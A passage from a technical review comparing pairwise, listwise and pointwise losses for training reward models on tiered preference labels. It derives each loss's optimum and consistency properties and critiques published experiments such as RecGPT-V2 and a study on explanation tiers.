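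Tiers can also bias the pairwise loss, even when people do follow the Plackett-Luce model. Suppose three answers have strengths $e^r$ of 3, 2 and 1, and the labels show only which answer came last. The strongest answer comes last 15% of the time and the middle one 26.7% of the time. In the pairs made from these labels, the strongest answer therefore beats the middle one with odds of 1.78 to 1, while the true odds are 1.5 to 1. Training with the pairwise loss gives the right order but exaggerates the gap. The tiered contrastive loss has the same bias, because it is identical to the pairwise loss when the lower tier contains one answer. The exact partition likelihood would recover the true odds.

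Real tier labels fit the theory less well, because a judge who rates each answer separately doesn't produce a Plackett-Luce ranking and may put any number of answers in a tier. The full likelihood is more efficient for complete rankings, but that doesn't show that a listwise loss is more efficient for tier labels.

### Pairs that share answers

Counting pairs can overstate the size of a dataset. A ranking of nine answers produces 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them. When the pairs were shuffled, InstructGPT's reward model could train on the same answer in eight separate updates during one pass through the data, which explains the overfitting described earlier. Keeping each prompt's pairs together combined those eight comparisons in a single update. It also saved computation, because the model processed each answer once instead of eight times.

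OpenAI solved the problem by changing how it grouped the data while keeping the loss pairwise. An experiment that keeps lists together for a listwise loss but shuffles the pairs for its pairwise baseline would therefore test two changes at once.

Grouping also means deciding how much each prompt should count. Summing the pairwise losses gives a prompt with nine ranked answers six times as many terms as a prompt with four. Averaging them, as OpenAI did, gives both prompts the same weight. A ranking of nine carries 18.5 bits and a ranking of four carries 4.6, so by this measure summing gives the longer list too much weight and averaging gives it too little.

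### Near-certain preferences

When a preference is almost certain, a tiny change in its probability means a large change in scores. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, examined how this affects predictions for pairs missing from the training data. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds that $i$ beats $j$ equal the odds that $i$ beats $k$ times the odds that $k$ beats $j$. Suppose $k$ beats $j$ with probability 0.02. If $i$ beats $k$ with probability 0.9801, the model predicts that $i$ beats $j$ about half the time. If the probability that $i$ beats $k$ rises by about two percentage points, to 0.9999, the predicted probability that $i$ beats $j$ rises to 0.995. (Xu and Kankanhalli give 0.96, but their formula yields 0.995.)

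Tier labels create one-sided preferences, because an S answer beats a B answer in every pair. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that Plackett-Luce models that rank more than two answers are sensitive over a smaller range of probabilities than Bradley-Terry models, and they suggest that longer rankings may make value alignment more robust.

The proof doesn't support that suggestion well, because it compares two different quantities. For Bradley-Terry, it measures changes in the probability that one answer beats another. For Plackett-Luce, it measures changes in the probability of an entire ranking, which tends to be small because it is a product of several factors below 1. Given the same scores, the two models assign every pair the same probability and have the same sensitivity in the example above.

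Their experiment used only pairs to train Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO on invented preferences among a dog, a cat and a bird. The first animal in an order beat the second in 99% of the examples comparing them, and they varied how often the second beat the third. No example compared the first with the third. The trained model's preference between those two swung from near 0 to near 1 after fairly small changes in the data, but not always where the theory predicted.

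### Doubtful rankings

Wu and colleagues address a more ordinary problem, which is that part of a ranking may be wrong. Their robust loss mixes the Plackett-Luce loss for the observed ranking $\pi$ with the loss for the worst possible ranking:

$$L = (1-\rho)\,L_{\text{PL}}(\pi) + \rho\,\max_{\pi'} L_{\text{PL}}(\pi')$$

The parameter $\rho$ sets how much to distrust the label. Wu and colleagues prove that the worst of the $K!$ rankings is always the order from the lowest current score to the highest, so sorting the scores finds it. With scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1 for S, A and B, the observed ranking has a loss of 1.20 and the reverse ranking has a loss of 2.50. Setting $\rho$ to 0.05 gives a combined loss of 1.27. For two answers that the model already orders correctly, the combined loss is the soft-label loss with a probability of $1-\rho$, so it also stops the gap between their scores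 from growing without limit.

They tested the loss by training policies without a separate reward model. Each UltraFeedback prompt had four ranked answers. They corrupted the training rankings either by swapping the two neighboring answers with the closest ratings or by moving a lower-ranked answer to first place. The table gives Kendall's $\tau$ on clean rankings for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. This measure is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

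| Training rankings | Pairwise DPO | Plackett-Luce | Robust Plackett-Luce ($\rho = 0.05$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Close answers swapped in all | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| Wrong answer first in 40% | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 |
| Wrong answer first in all | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

Plackett-Luce beats pairwise DPO in every row, but the comparison probably doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. Wu and colleagues describe the baseline as using chosen–rejected comparisons, which with UltraFeedback usually means one pair per prompt. If every ranking has the wrong answer first, the chosen answer in each of these pairs is wrongly promoted. The full ranking still has the other three answers in the right order, as would a dataset containing all six pairs. Neither loss was consistently better on the smaller Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters), which scored 0.298 with pairs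 and 0.288 with Plackett-Luce on clean rankings.

In another experiment, a fixed reward model ranked answers that the policy generated during training. Increasing the list from two answers to four didn't reliably help without the robust correction. The reward model scored the trained 8-billion-parameter policy's answer above the original model's on 67.2% of prompts with lists of two, and on 65.6% with lists of four. With the correction set to $\rho = 0.05$, the figures were 69.5% and 71.9%. Wu and colleagues suggest that longer lists provide more information but also require finer distinctions from the reward model, which adds errors. But with $\rho = 0.02$, the figures were 66.0% and 65.2%, so the 2.4-point gain from longer lists at $\rho = 0.05$ could be chance.

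### The same kind of ranking, with two losses

A fairer test would give both losses full rankings collected in the same way. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) ran one in August 2026 with a simulated robot arm that had to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. After each attempt, GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, received four groups of three, four or five images from past attempts and ranked the images in each group by progress on the task. A reward model learned from these rankings, and its scores were used to train the robot's policy.

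Katkuri and colleagues trained the reward model with the Plackett-Luce loss in one version, and in the other split each ranking into all its pairs and used the Bradley-Terry loss. Both used the same list lengths, number of queries and random sampling of images, although the images differed as the policies diverged. They repeated each setting with five random seeds and tested each final policy on 20 attempts.

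| Task | Images per list | Plackett-Luce success | All-pairs success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 3 | 74% | 83% |
| Open drawer | 4 | 86% | 84% |
| Open drawer | 5 | 81% | 89% |
| Close door | 3 | 40% | 44% |
| Close door | 4 | 48% | 52% |
| Close door | 5 | 54% | 47% |
| Press button | 3 | 22% | 36% |
| Press button | 4 | 41% | 45% |
| Press button | 5 | 26% | 7% |

The pairwise loss did better in six of the nine settings and had an average success rate of 54%, against 52% for Plackett-Luce. Neither lead means much, because runs of the same setting often ranged from near 0% to 100%. The only difference that looked significant was Plackett-Luce's 26% against 7% for the button with lists of five ($p = 0.045$), and correcting for the nine comparisons raised the $p$-value to 0.405. Katkuri and colleagues cite the uncorrected result as evidence that keeping the full ranking can help, but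 one such result in nine tests is weak evidence. Five seeds are also too few to rule out a useful advantage for either loss.

The longer rankings brought no clear benefit either. A baseline that collected only four separate pairs after each attempt succeeded 89% of the time with the drawer, 39% with the door and 38% with the button, an average of 55%. A ranking of five contains ten pairs, so the listwise versions had up to ten times as many comparisons to learn from. The image model may have ranked large groups less accurately, since its instructions required a complete order even when the differences were subtle.

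The choice of images had a much larger effect in a small follow-up on the drawer task. With Plackett-Luce and a single ranking of three images after each attempt, the success rate over three seeds was 27% when the images were random and 93% when Katkuri and colleagues chose them from different stages of the task.

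## Which loss separates the tiers?

The optimum of each loss is the set of scores that minimizes it. We can calculate it from the formula alone if we treat each answer's score as a number that training can set freely. But a real reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters, and its training usually stops early. The optimum therefore shows the direction in which training pushes the scores, though a trained model's scores may still be far from it.

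### When the labels are certain

If the labels contain no errors and scores can take any value, squared error is lowest when every score equals its tier number. Neighbouring tiers therefore end up one point apart.

The pairwise and tiered contrastive losses have no such resting point, because they keep pushing correctly ordered scores further apart. The gap therefore depends on how long training lasts. With a learning rate of 0.1, plain gradient descent on one pair opens a gap of about 2.9 after 100 steps, 5.3 after 1,000 and 7.6 after 10,000. A penalty on large scores creates a finite optimum, but the gap then depends on the penalty the developer chooses. If the penalty is $\frac{\lambda}{2}$ times the sum of the squared scores, the gap is 2.1 when $\lambda$ is 0.1 and 3.9 when $\lambda$ is 0.01.

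The labels also don't determine how the S–A gap compares with the A–B gap. With equally many answers in each tier, long training under either loss makes the two gaps nearly equal, because the loss always pushes harder on the smaller one. Losses that use only the order of the tiers can therefore also produce the equal spacing that squared error explicitly assumes.

ListNet, as noted earlier, does stop at a finite gap. The model's softmax probabilities match the target probabilities $q_i$ exactly when

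$$r_i = t_i + c$$

where $c$ is the same for all answers to the prompt. ListNet thus reproduces the spacing of the tier numbers but leaves the overall level open. Close to the optimum, the loss exceeds its minimum by approximately

$$\frac12\sum_i q_i\,(e_i-\bar e)^2,\qquad e_i=r_i-t_i,\quad \bar e=\sum_i q_i e_i$$

This is a squared error that ignores any shift common to the whole list and gives more weight to higher tiers. With tiers numbered 1 to 3, an S answer gets about 7.4 times the weight of a B answer. So although ListNet is a listwise loss, it is more like regression than like the tiered contrastive loss.

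Xia and colleagues consider ListNet's finite target a drawback because the loss rises when the score gap exceeds the label gap, even if the order is right. They compared ListNet with ListMLE by using a linear model to rank lists of 15 points. ListMLE ranked 92% of the lists perfectly, while ListNet ranked between 77% and 92% perfectly, depending on the formula that turned positions into target scores. A bad choice of spacing can therefore also spoil the order when the model is too simple to fit that spacing. For reward models, though, a finite target has the advantage of keeping the scale of the scores similar across training runs.

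### When the labels are uncertain

Now suppose a judge labels two answers independently, putting the first in tier S 80% of the time and tier A 20% of the time, and the second in tier S 20% of the time and tier A 80% of the time. Minimizing squared error gives each answer a score equal to its average label, 2.8 for the first and 2.2 for the second, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.6.

The first answer gets the higher tier with probability 0.64 and the lower tier with probability 0.04. Otherwise the tiers are equal and produce no pair. The pairwise loss is lowest when the predicted odds are 16 to 1, which means a gap of $\ln 16 \approx 2.77$. With only two answers, the tiered contrastive loss has the same optimum.

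| Loss | Gap with certain labels | Gap with uncertain labels |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1 | 0.60 |
| ListNet | 1 | 0.57 |
| Pairwise or tiered contrastive | No limit | 2.77 |

Squared error narrows the gap between two answers' scores only to the extent that their labels are uncertain. With a pairwise loss, the gap reflects how reliably judges can tell the two answers apart. If every judge notices a flaw, the pairwise loss pushes the scores far apart even when the flaw is trivial.

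WildReward's ordinal loss ends up in the same place as squared error. Setting its gradient to zero gives

$$\sum_k \sigma(r-\zeta_k) = \mathbb{E}[t]-1$$

where $\mathbb{E}[t]$ is the answer's average label. WildReward's reward is 1 plus the sum on the left, so at the optimum it equals the average label exactly. The learned thresholds can help a real model fit the data, but they don't change the reward that a perfect fit would produce.

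These optima can also be used to check experiments. Bailleux and colleagues drew each explanation's quality score at random from a range for its tier, with ranges running from 0.70–1.00 for gold down to 0–0.30 for nonsense. (They then adjusted the scores slightly for wording, which the following estimates ignore.) A model that identifies the tier but can't predict the random part would minimize squared error by giving gold explanations 0.85 and nonsense ones 0.15, a spread of 0.70. ListNet's optimum has about the same spread.

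RankNet's optimum spreads the tiers much further apart than ListNet's. The ranges of neighbouring tiers overlap, so a good explanation outscores a gold one in about 11% of draws, and reversal rates are similar for the other neighbouring tiers. The log-odds for the four neighbouring pairs add up to more than 7 points, over ten times ListNet's spread. Yet in the trained models, ListNet separated the tiers most and squared error barely separated them. The losses' optima can't explain that result, so the cause must lie in training.

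### Scores between 0 and 1

A sigmoid on the reward model's output, as in RecGPT-V2, limits the gaps between scores but creates a new problem for the tiered contrastive loss.

Suppose a prompt has $n$ answers in each of the three tiers, the labels are certain, and the temperature is 1. S answers never appear as opponents, so raising their scores always lowers the loss, and their scores go to 1. B answers appear only as opponents, so their scores go to 0. The loss pushes the A answers' scores both up and down. Let $a$ be their common score.

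Each A answer competes with $n$ B answers, which pushes its score up with a force of

$$\frac{n}{e^{a}+n}$$

It is also an opponent in the contests of the $n$ S answers, which together push its score down with a force of

$$\frac{n\,e^{a}}{e+n\,e^{a}+n}$$

Setting the two forces equal and multiplying out gives $e^{2a}+n\,e^{a}=e+n+n\,e^{a}$. The middle terms cancel, leaving

$$a=\tfrac12\ln(e+n)$$

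With one answer per tier, $a$ is 0.66. It is 0.78 with two and 0.95 with four. With five it would be 1.02, which is above the upper limit of 1, so the A answers stop at 1 and tie with the S answers, leaving only two score levels for the three tiers at the optimum.

This happens because, as described earlier, scores between 0 and 1 prevent the softmax from giving an A answer more than about 2.7 times the weight of a B answer. With five answers per tier and the A answers at 1, about a quarter of the downward push from each S answer lands on B answers that can't fall any further. By contrast, all of the upward push in an A answer's own contest goes to that answer.

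The all-pairs logistic loss puts A at 0.5 for any $n$, because the force from S is proportional to $\sigma(a-1)$ and the force from B to $\sigma(-a)$, and these are equal halfway between S and B. Squared error and ListNet, both with targets of 1, 0.5 and 0, also put A at 0.5.

Equal numbers per tier are a special case, however. If the numbers of S, A and B answers are $n_S$, $n_A$ and $n_B$, the optimum for the tiered loss satisfies

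$$n_S\,e^{2a}+(n_S-n_A)\,n_B\,e^{a}=n_B\,(e+n_B)$$

unless the solution lies outside the allowed range, in which case the A answers stop at the nearer end. The table gives the score of the A answers for three groups of six.

| Answers in S, A and B | Tiered contrastive | All pairs | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

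When a group has three S answers and one B answer, average answers score the same as bad ones, and the all-pairs loss does no better than the tiered loss. A sum over pairs is therefore safe only when S and B answers are about equally common. Squared error avoids the problem because each answer's target doesn't depend on the other answers in the group.

A trained model may never reach these ties. With five answers per tier, the tiered loss summed over one S answer and one A answer is 3.10 when A is at 1 and 3.16 when A is at 0.5, a difference of 2%. Training that stops early could therefore leave A almost anywhere between 0.5 and 1. Early updates also favor the right order, because when all scores start equal, the push on each S answer is more than twice the push on each A answer.

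The *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* does not give the temperature or the number of answers per tier in its training groups, so the calculation shows that the formula can produce a tie, not that it did so in that system. A tie would matter most for the recommendation lines, where the reward model's score is the main reward, because the policy would not be rewarded for improving an average line to a superior one.

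### Changing the temperature or the weights

Dividing all scores by a temperature $\tau$ before the softmax has the same effect as widening their range from $[0,1]$ to $[0,1/\tau]$. With $n$ answers in each tier, the optimum becomes

$$a=\frac{\tau}{2}\ln\!\big(e^{1/\tau}+n\big)$$

again with an upper limit of 1.

| Answers per tier | $\tau=1$ | $\tau=0.5$ | $\tau=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
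| 4 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.51 |

It takes 48 answers per tier for S and A to tie at a temperature of 0.5, and more than 20,000 at 0.2. As with InfoNCE, lowering the temperature also makes the loss more sensitive to wrong labels on high-scoring competing answers.

Reweighting also works. With five answers per tier, multiplying the terms for S answers by about 1.46 moves A back to 0.5. The right factor depends on the group, ranging from 1.23 for one answer per tier to about 1.6 for very large tiers. Averaging the exponentials within each opposing tier and the contests within each tier instead puts A at 0.66 for any mix of answers. For the pairwise loss, averaging separately over the S–A, S–B and A–B pairs puts A at 0.5 for any mix.

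### Which losses recover the right order?

Separating the tiers is of little use if the model puts them in the wrong order. Ranking theorists call a loss consistent if a model that minimizes it on unlimited data also minimizes the ranking errors people care about. Whether a loss is consistent depends on how those errors are counted.

Xia and colleagues count a ranking as wrong if even one item is out of place. They prove that ListMLE and ListNet are both consistent by this measure if, for each pair of neighbours in the best order, any ranking with the better item ahead is more likely to be the true one than the same ranking with the two swapped. Consistency therefore gives no reason to prefer either loss over the other. The theorem also fits tier labels poorly. When Xia and colleagues used documents with three levels of relevance, they chose one full ranking at random from those that agreed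 with the levels. Two documents of the same level were then equally likely to come in either order, which breaks the condition. A later paper by Xia, Liu and Li, *Statistical Consistency of Top-k Ranking*, covers the case where only the top positions matter, which is closer to best-of-N sampling.

Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2010) prove the best-known result on pairwise losses in *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms*. They measure ranking error as a weighted count of misordered pairs, and show that a broad class of convex pairwise losses, including the logistic loss, can lead to the wrong order even when the preferences contain little conflict, and that adding margins doesn't prevent this.

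One proof uses three answers and annotations that each compare two of them. Answer 1 beats answer 2 in 25% of the annotations, 2 beats 3 in 1%, 1 beats 3 in 50%, and 3 beats 1 in 24%. The order 1, 2, 3 contradicts 24% of the annotations, and no other order contradicts fewer. But minimizing the plain logistic loss gives the three answers scores of 0, −3.26 and −0.79, which ranks answer 3 above answer 2. Answer 2 scores so low because it loses every comparison with answer 1, and its wins over answer 3 are too rare to offset this.

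Complete tier labels couldn't produce these annotations. If answer 1 is in a higher tier than answer 2, answer 3 can't be in the same tier as both, so the labels must also rank it against at least one of them. For complete tier labels, Lan, Guo and colleagues prove in *Statistical Consistency of Ranking Methods in A Rank-Differentiable Probability Space* that weighted pairwise losses, including RankNet's, are consistent if the following holds for every pair in which one answer should rank above the other: swapping the pair's labels in a set that puts the better answer in the higher tier never makes the set more probable, and it makes at least one such set less probable.

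If the judge labels each answer independently, the condition requires that, for any two tiers, the better answer has at least as high odds of landing in the higher tier rather than the lower. Ordinary labelling noise will often satisfy this, but an answer that divides judges may not. Suppose 55% of judges give one answer an S and the other 45% give it a B, while a second answer always gets an A. Ranking the divisive answer first contradicts 45% of the judges, and ranking it second contradicts 55%, so it should come first if all mistakes count equally. If confusing A with B counts twice as much as confusing S with A, the expected penalty is 0.90 for ranking it first and 0.55 for ranking it second, so it should come second.

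So with three or more tiers, there may be no single right order until someone decides how heavily to penalize each kind of ranking error. *Ranking Data with Continuous Labels through Oriented Recursive Partitions* (2018) notes that an optimal ranking, which is guaranteed to exist with two tiers, isn't guaranteed with three or more. *Ranking Data with Ordinal Labels* describes a condition on the odds, like the one above, that guarantees an optimal ranking exists.

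Once the costs are fixed, three tiers have a simple solution. Lee and Uematsu (2013), in *Statistical Consistency of Multipartite Ranking*, prove that the best order follows the ratio

$$\frac{c_{AB}\,P(A)+c_{SB}\,P(S)}{c_{SB}\,P(B)+c_{SA}\,P(A)}$$

where $P(S)$, $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ are an answer's tier probabilities and $c_{SB}$, for example, is the cost of ranking a B answer above an S answer. If all three costs are equal, this is the order learned by the proportional odds model, a standard form of ordinal regression. If confusing S with B costs twice as much as a one-tier mistake, it is the order of the average labels, which squared error learns.

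The result for squared error extends to any number of tiers. Let the cost of misranking two answers be the distance between their tier numbers. The expected cost of ranking answer $i$ below answer $j$, minus the expected cost of the opposite order, is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(t_i-t_j,0)]-\mathbb{E}[\max(t_j-t_i,0)]=\mathbb{E}[t_i]-\mathbb{E}[t_j]$$

so the answer with the higher average label should always come first. This holds even if the judge's errors on the two answers are related. *Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels* (2025) also derives optimal scores for costs based on tier distance. For yes-or-no labels, *Consistent Multilabel Ranking through Univariate Losses* (2012) likewise finds that pointwise losses can be consistent where convex pairwise ones fail because the labels depend on one another. The equal spacing of tier numbers, which looks arbitrary as a description of quality,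 amounts here to a statement about which mistakes are worst.

To restore consistency, Duchi and colleagues propose a loss that is linear in the score differences, plus a penalty on large scores. With a quadratic penalty, each answer's optimal score is proportional to its weighted wins minus its weighted losses. If the weights are tier distances, the score is proportional to the answer's average label minus its group's average, so the comparison loss becomes a regression with the prompt's overall level removed. A follow-up, *The asymptotics of ranking algorithms* (2012), shows that combining several partial judgements before applying the loss can also restore consistency. With tier labels, a developer could do this by averaging several judges' labels for each answer.

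Consistency is a weak guide to performance on limited data. Duchi and colleagues' loss beat the usual ranking losses in an experiment with recommendations, but Lan and colleagues point to another comparison in which a standard pairwise method outperformed a consistent loss. The consistency theorems also don't cover the tiered contrastive loss, except where it coincides with a simpler one. A guarantee that holds for unbounded scores can also fail when scores are bounded. Lan and colleagues' proof relies on the gradient being zero at the optimum, but the gradient can be nonzero when the optimum is at the end of a bounded range. This is how the all-pairs loss can tie average answers with bad ones in a group with three S answers and one B.

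## Two direct comparisons on tiered labels

Two studies have each trained text reward models with pointwise and listwise losses on the same tier labels, then used each model to train a policy. Both report a better policy with the listwise loss. The *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* gives its comparison in one small table. Bailleux and colleagues give much more detail, enough to show that several of their figures can't all be right.

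### RecGPT-V2

The RecGPT-V2 paper compares the two kinds of reward model on both of the system's tasks. For product predictions, it checks whether the top 30 match the categories of products the user looked at or bought. For recommendation lines, annotators counted a line as high quality only if it met all seven criteria.

| System | Hit rate, product predictions | High-quality recommendation lines |
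|---|---|---|
| RecGPT-V1, the previous system | 26.29% | 36.03% |
| RecGPT-V2 with a pointwise reward model | 31.24% | 37.64% |
| RecGPT-V2 with a listwise reward model | 32.60% | 40.73% |

Switching from the pointwise to the listwise model added 1.36 percentage points on product predictions and 3.09 on recommendation lines. These gains account for about a fifth of the new system's total improvement over the old one on product predictions and about two thirds on recommendation lines.

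The report doesn't specify which pointwise loss it used, which makes the result hard to interpret. A classifier that used the most likely tier as its reward would be easy to beat because it would give many responses the same score. Ordinal regression would be a much stronger baseline.

The table also has no pairwise baseline, so it can't show whether the policy benefited from listwise comparison in particular or would have benefited as much from pairwise comparison.

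The report also omits how often each reward model ranked held-out answers correctly. The listwise model may have been more accurate, or its scores may just have suited the training algorithm better. RecGPT-V2's version of GRPO subtracts the group average from each reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a reward model that spaces its scores more widely produces larger policy updates.

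The table includes no repeated runs or margins of error, and the report doesn't give the number of recommendation lines that the annotators rated. The annotators would have needed to rate about 1,900 lines from each system for a difference of 3.09 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. This calculation ignores any variation between training runs.

The result for product predictions says less about the loss than the result for recommendation lines, because the reward model played only a minor part in the reward:

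$$R = R_{\text{acc}}\cdot\mathbb{1}[R_{\text{align}}\ge\tau_{\text{align}}]\cdot\mathbb{1}[R_{\text{div}}\ge\tau_{\text{div}}]\cdot\mathbb{1}[R_{\text{len}}\ge\tau_{\text{len}}]$$

Here $R_{\text{acc}}$ measures how many of the user's actual categories the policy predicted, and $R_{\text{align}}$ is the reward model's average score for the predictions. The other two terms measure diversity and length. If $R_{\text{align}}$, diversity or length falls below its threshold $\tau$, the reward is zero. The reward model's score therefore affects the reward only by being above or below the threshold. The same threshold can be strict for one reward model and lenient for another if their losses spread scores differently, so the 1.36 points could reflect how strict the threshold was for each model.

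How the developers combined the rewards mattered more than the loss. When they added the four rewards together instead of using gates, the hit rate was 27.38%, lower than the policy's 29.20% before reinforcement learning. The report is also unclear about which loss the gate's reward model used, because it describes the training data as preference pairs in one section and as tiers in another.

For recommendation lines, the reward is the reward model's score, as long as the line differs enough from recent ones. The 3.09-point gain is therefore the better evidence for the listwise loss, although it comes from the task where the judge's labels agreed with people less often.

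The developers also ran a two-week online test in which RecGPT-V2 and RecGPT-V1 each served 1% of Taobao's traffic. RecGPT-V2's click-through rate on product recommendations was 3.01% higher. But RecGPT-V2 also had a new architecture, new prompts and a new judge, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

### Five tiers of explanation

The study by Bailleux and colleagues (*Findings of ACL*, July 2026) covers all three families of loss. Its task is natural-language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) supports, contradicts or leaves open another (the hypothesis). Each group of training examples contains five explanations of the verdict, one from each tier, with quality scores between 0 and 1. The main dataset, e-SNLI, supplied 50,000 human-written explanations for the top tier.

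Bailleux and colleagues trained small language models to score the explanations. To measure how well each loss kept the tiers apart, they divided the standard deviation of the model's scores by that of the true scores. This separation ratio is 1 when the model's scores are as spread out as the true scores. They then used some of these reward models to train GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) with PPO.

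| Loss | Rank correlation | Separation ratio | PPO steps to convergence | Rated quality of explanations (out of 5) | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.512 | 0.089 | Did not converge | 2.9 | 34% |
| Binary (Bradley-Terry) | 0.547 | 0.124 | 3,200 | 3.2 | 18% |
| RankNet | 0.682 | 0.341 | 1,800 | Not given | Not given |
| ApproxNDCG | 0.721 | 0.523 | 1,400 | Not given | Not given |
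| ListNet | 0.920 | 0.920 | 1,000 | 4.1 | 9% |

ApproxNDCG is a listwise loss that approximates NDCG, a web-search measure of ranking quality that gives the most weight to the top positions. The paper also reports NDCG scores, which range from 0.789 for squared error to 0.996 for ListNet. These scores look high partly because even a random order of five explanations would score roughly 0.7 to 0.85, depending on how the formula weights the tiers.

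Bailleux and colleagues blame the failure of squared error on "score compression". In their example about the man playing guitar, the squared-error model scored the gold explanation 0.51 and the nonsense one 0.48, while the ListNet model scored them 0.91 and 0.13. They argue that PPO can't learn from differences as small as 0.01. The policy trained with the squared-error model did worse than a model trained only to write explanations, which scored 3.1 for quality and made errors 28% of the time.

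The policy results need more support than the paper gives them. It doesn't define convergence or explain who rated the explanations. It says PPO training lasted 3,000 steps, yet reports that the binary model's policy converged at step 3,200. The reward models were also trained mostly on templates but had to score GPT-2's own writing, which may not resemble them.

### How far should squared error compress the scores?

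The published score ranges make it possible to calculate how much compression squared error should cause. As noted earlier, the best such model gives each explanation its tier's average score. From gold to nonsense, these averages are 0.85, 0.675, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15. Their variance is 0.0631, and the random variation within tiers adds 0.0104, for a total of 0.0735. The best squared-error model therefore has a separation ratio of

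$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0631}{0.0735}}\approx 0.93$$

At its optimum, squared error should narrow the spread by about 7%. The reported ratio of 0.089 means the spread narrowed by 91%, so the trained model was far from that optimum.

Getting close to that optimum should have been easy. When the premise supports the hypothesis, the template for a fair explanation is "The premise supports the hypothesis." The nonsense template is a fixed sentence about penguins and umbrellas. A model could learn the average score for each sentence without understanding the premise.

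A weak training signal doesn't explain the failure either. If all five scores start at 0.495, the gradient raising the gold explanation's score has magnitude 0.14 under squared error averaged over the group and 0.08 under ListNet. The optimizer, AdamW, also largely cancels differences in the overall size of the gradient.

The reported training loss adds to the doubt. If the model's scores have $k$ times the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the true scores, the mean squared error can't be smaller than

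$$(1-k)^2\sigma^2$$

The loss reaches this minimum only if the scores are perfectly correlated with the labels. With a separation ratio of $k=0.089$ and $\sigma^2=0.0735$, the minimum is 0.061, but the paper reports a final training loss of 0.034, which would require a ratio of at least 0.32. The ratio was measured on validation data, so overfitting could explain some of the mismatch, but the validation explanations came from the same templates as the training ones.

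RankNet and ListNet have the same problem.

| Loss | Reported final training loss | Lowest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.034 | 0.061, given the separation ratio |
| RankNet | 0.110 | 0.50 per pair, given the range of scores |
| ListNet | 0.132 | About 1.57 per group, for any scores |

The RankNet model's scores had a range of 0.43. Even a correctly ordered pair separated by that full range has a loss of $\ln(1+e^{-0.43})\approx 0.50$, so the reported loss of 0.110 would require gaps of around 2 points.

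ListNet's loss can't fall below the entropy of its target probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. With labels between 0 and 1, the five targets are nearly equal, so this minimum is close to $\ln 5\approx 1.61$. Dividing the loss by the number of explanations would still leave a minimum of 0.31. Some implementations subtract the entropy, but then a model that had learned nothing and scored every explanation equally would have a loss of only about 0.04, which is better than 0.132.

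An undocumented temperature or a rescaling of the labels could explain these numbers. Either would also change the spread of the scores, so the separation ratios might reflect differences in scaling as well as in the losses. The paper describes the scores as raw outputs with no final activation.

The denominator of the ratio is doubtful too. An appendix table puts the standard deviation of the true scores at 0.481. That is close to 0.5, the maximum for scores between 0 and 1, which occurs only if half are 0 and half are 1. The published ranges imply about 0.27. With that value, the ratios in the appendix become 0.16 for squared error, 0.61 for RankNet, 0.93 for ApproxNDCG and 1.50 for ListNet. The order stays the same, but ListNet would exaggerate the differences between explanations by half, and ApproxNDCG would come closest to their true spread.

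### Other problems with the comparison

Binary classification had a separation ratio of 0.124 and RankNet had 0.341. Both use the Bradley-Terry formula, so something other than the formula nearly tripled the ratio. The paper lists the computation for the binary loss as growing in proportion to the number of explanations, and for RankNet as growing with the square of that number, which suggests that the binary model saw fewer pairs. Some of the gap between RankNet and ListNet could also come from differences other than the formula.

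The main table also seems to combine results from two language models. Its caption names RoBERTa-base, but its figures for squared error, RankNet and ApproxNDCG match those in an appendix table for DeBERTa-v3 to three decimal places. Only the ListNet row differs. For RoBERTa with ListNet, the main table gives an NDCG of 0.996 and a separation ratio of 0.920, while another appendix table gives 0.891 and 0.765.

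ListNet's lead is smaller among the DeBERTa results alone, where its rank correlation is 0.798, against 0.682 for RankNet and 0.512 for squared error. These correlations don't depend on the scale of the scores, so most of the objections above don't apply to them. They are the paper's strongest evidence that listwise losses can outperform pairwise ones on tier labels. Still, a model that recognized every tier would reach about 0.95, and all three losses favor such a model. The gap may therefore reflect how quickly the model learned with each loss under one training recipe, rather than how good a reward model each loss can produce.

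The labels may have been too easy for a comparison of losses. Four larger models, with 2.7 to 7 billion parameters, all ranked the explanations perfectly with ListNet. These scores are suspicious because the random draws sometimes put a good explanation above a gold one, which a model couldn't predict from the tiers alone. When Bailleux and colleagues tried ranges that didn't overlap, they dismissed the resulting perfect scores as a sign that the task was too easy.

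The human-written tier may also follow a template. The appendix gives a template for gold explanations, and its example closely follows that template's wording. If the gold explanations in the training data also follow it, a model could identify all five tiers by their style.

The abstract also claims that listwise losses work best with clearly separated tiers, while pairwise losses are "more robust to noisy natural annotations". The results by dataset don't support the claim about pairwise losses.

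| Dataset | RankNet, rank correlation | ListNet, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 0.689 | 0.812 |
| Delta-NLI | 0.674 | 0.795 |
| WinoWhy | 0.634 | 0.768 |
| MultiNLI | 0.612 | 0.741 |

ListNet leads on all four datasets by 0.12 to 0.13. Pairwise losses may well be more robust to label noise, because they concentrate less on a single competing item, but the paper didn't test this with either added label errors or naturally noisy labels.

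### Other comparisons from 2026

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, compared a listwise and a pointwise loss on tier labels for simulated robots. People or a program rated recordings of a robot's movements, for example as bad, neutral or good. Their method, R4, repeatedly samples one recording from each tier, ranks the sample by predicted total reward, and minimizes

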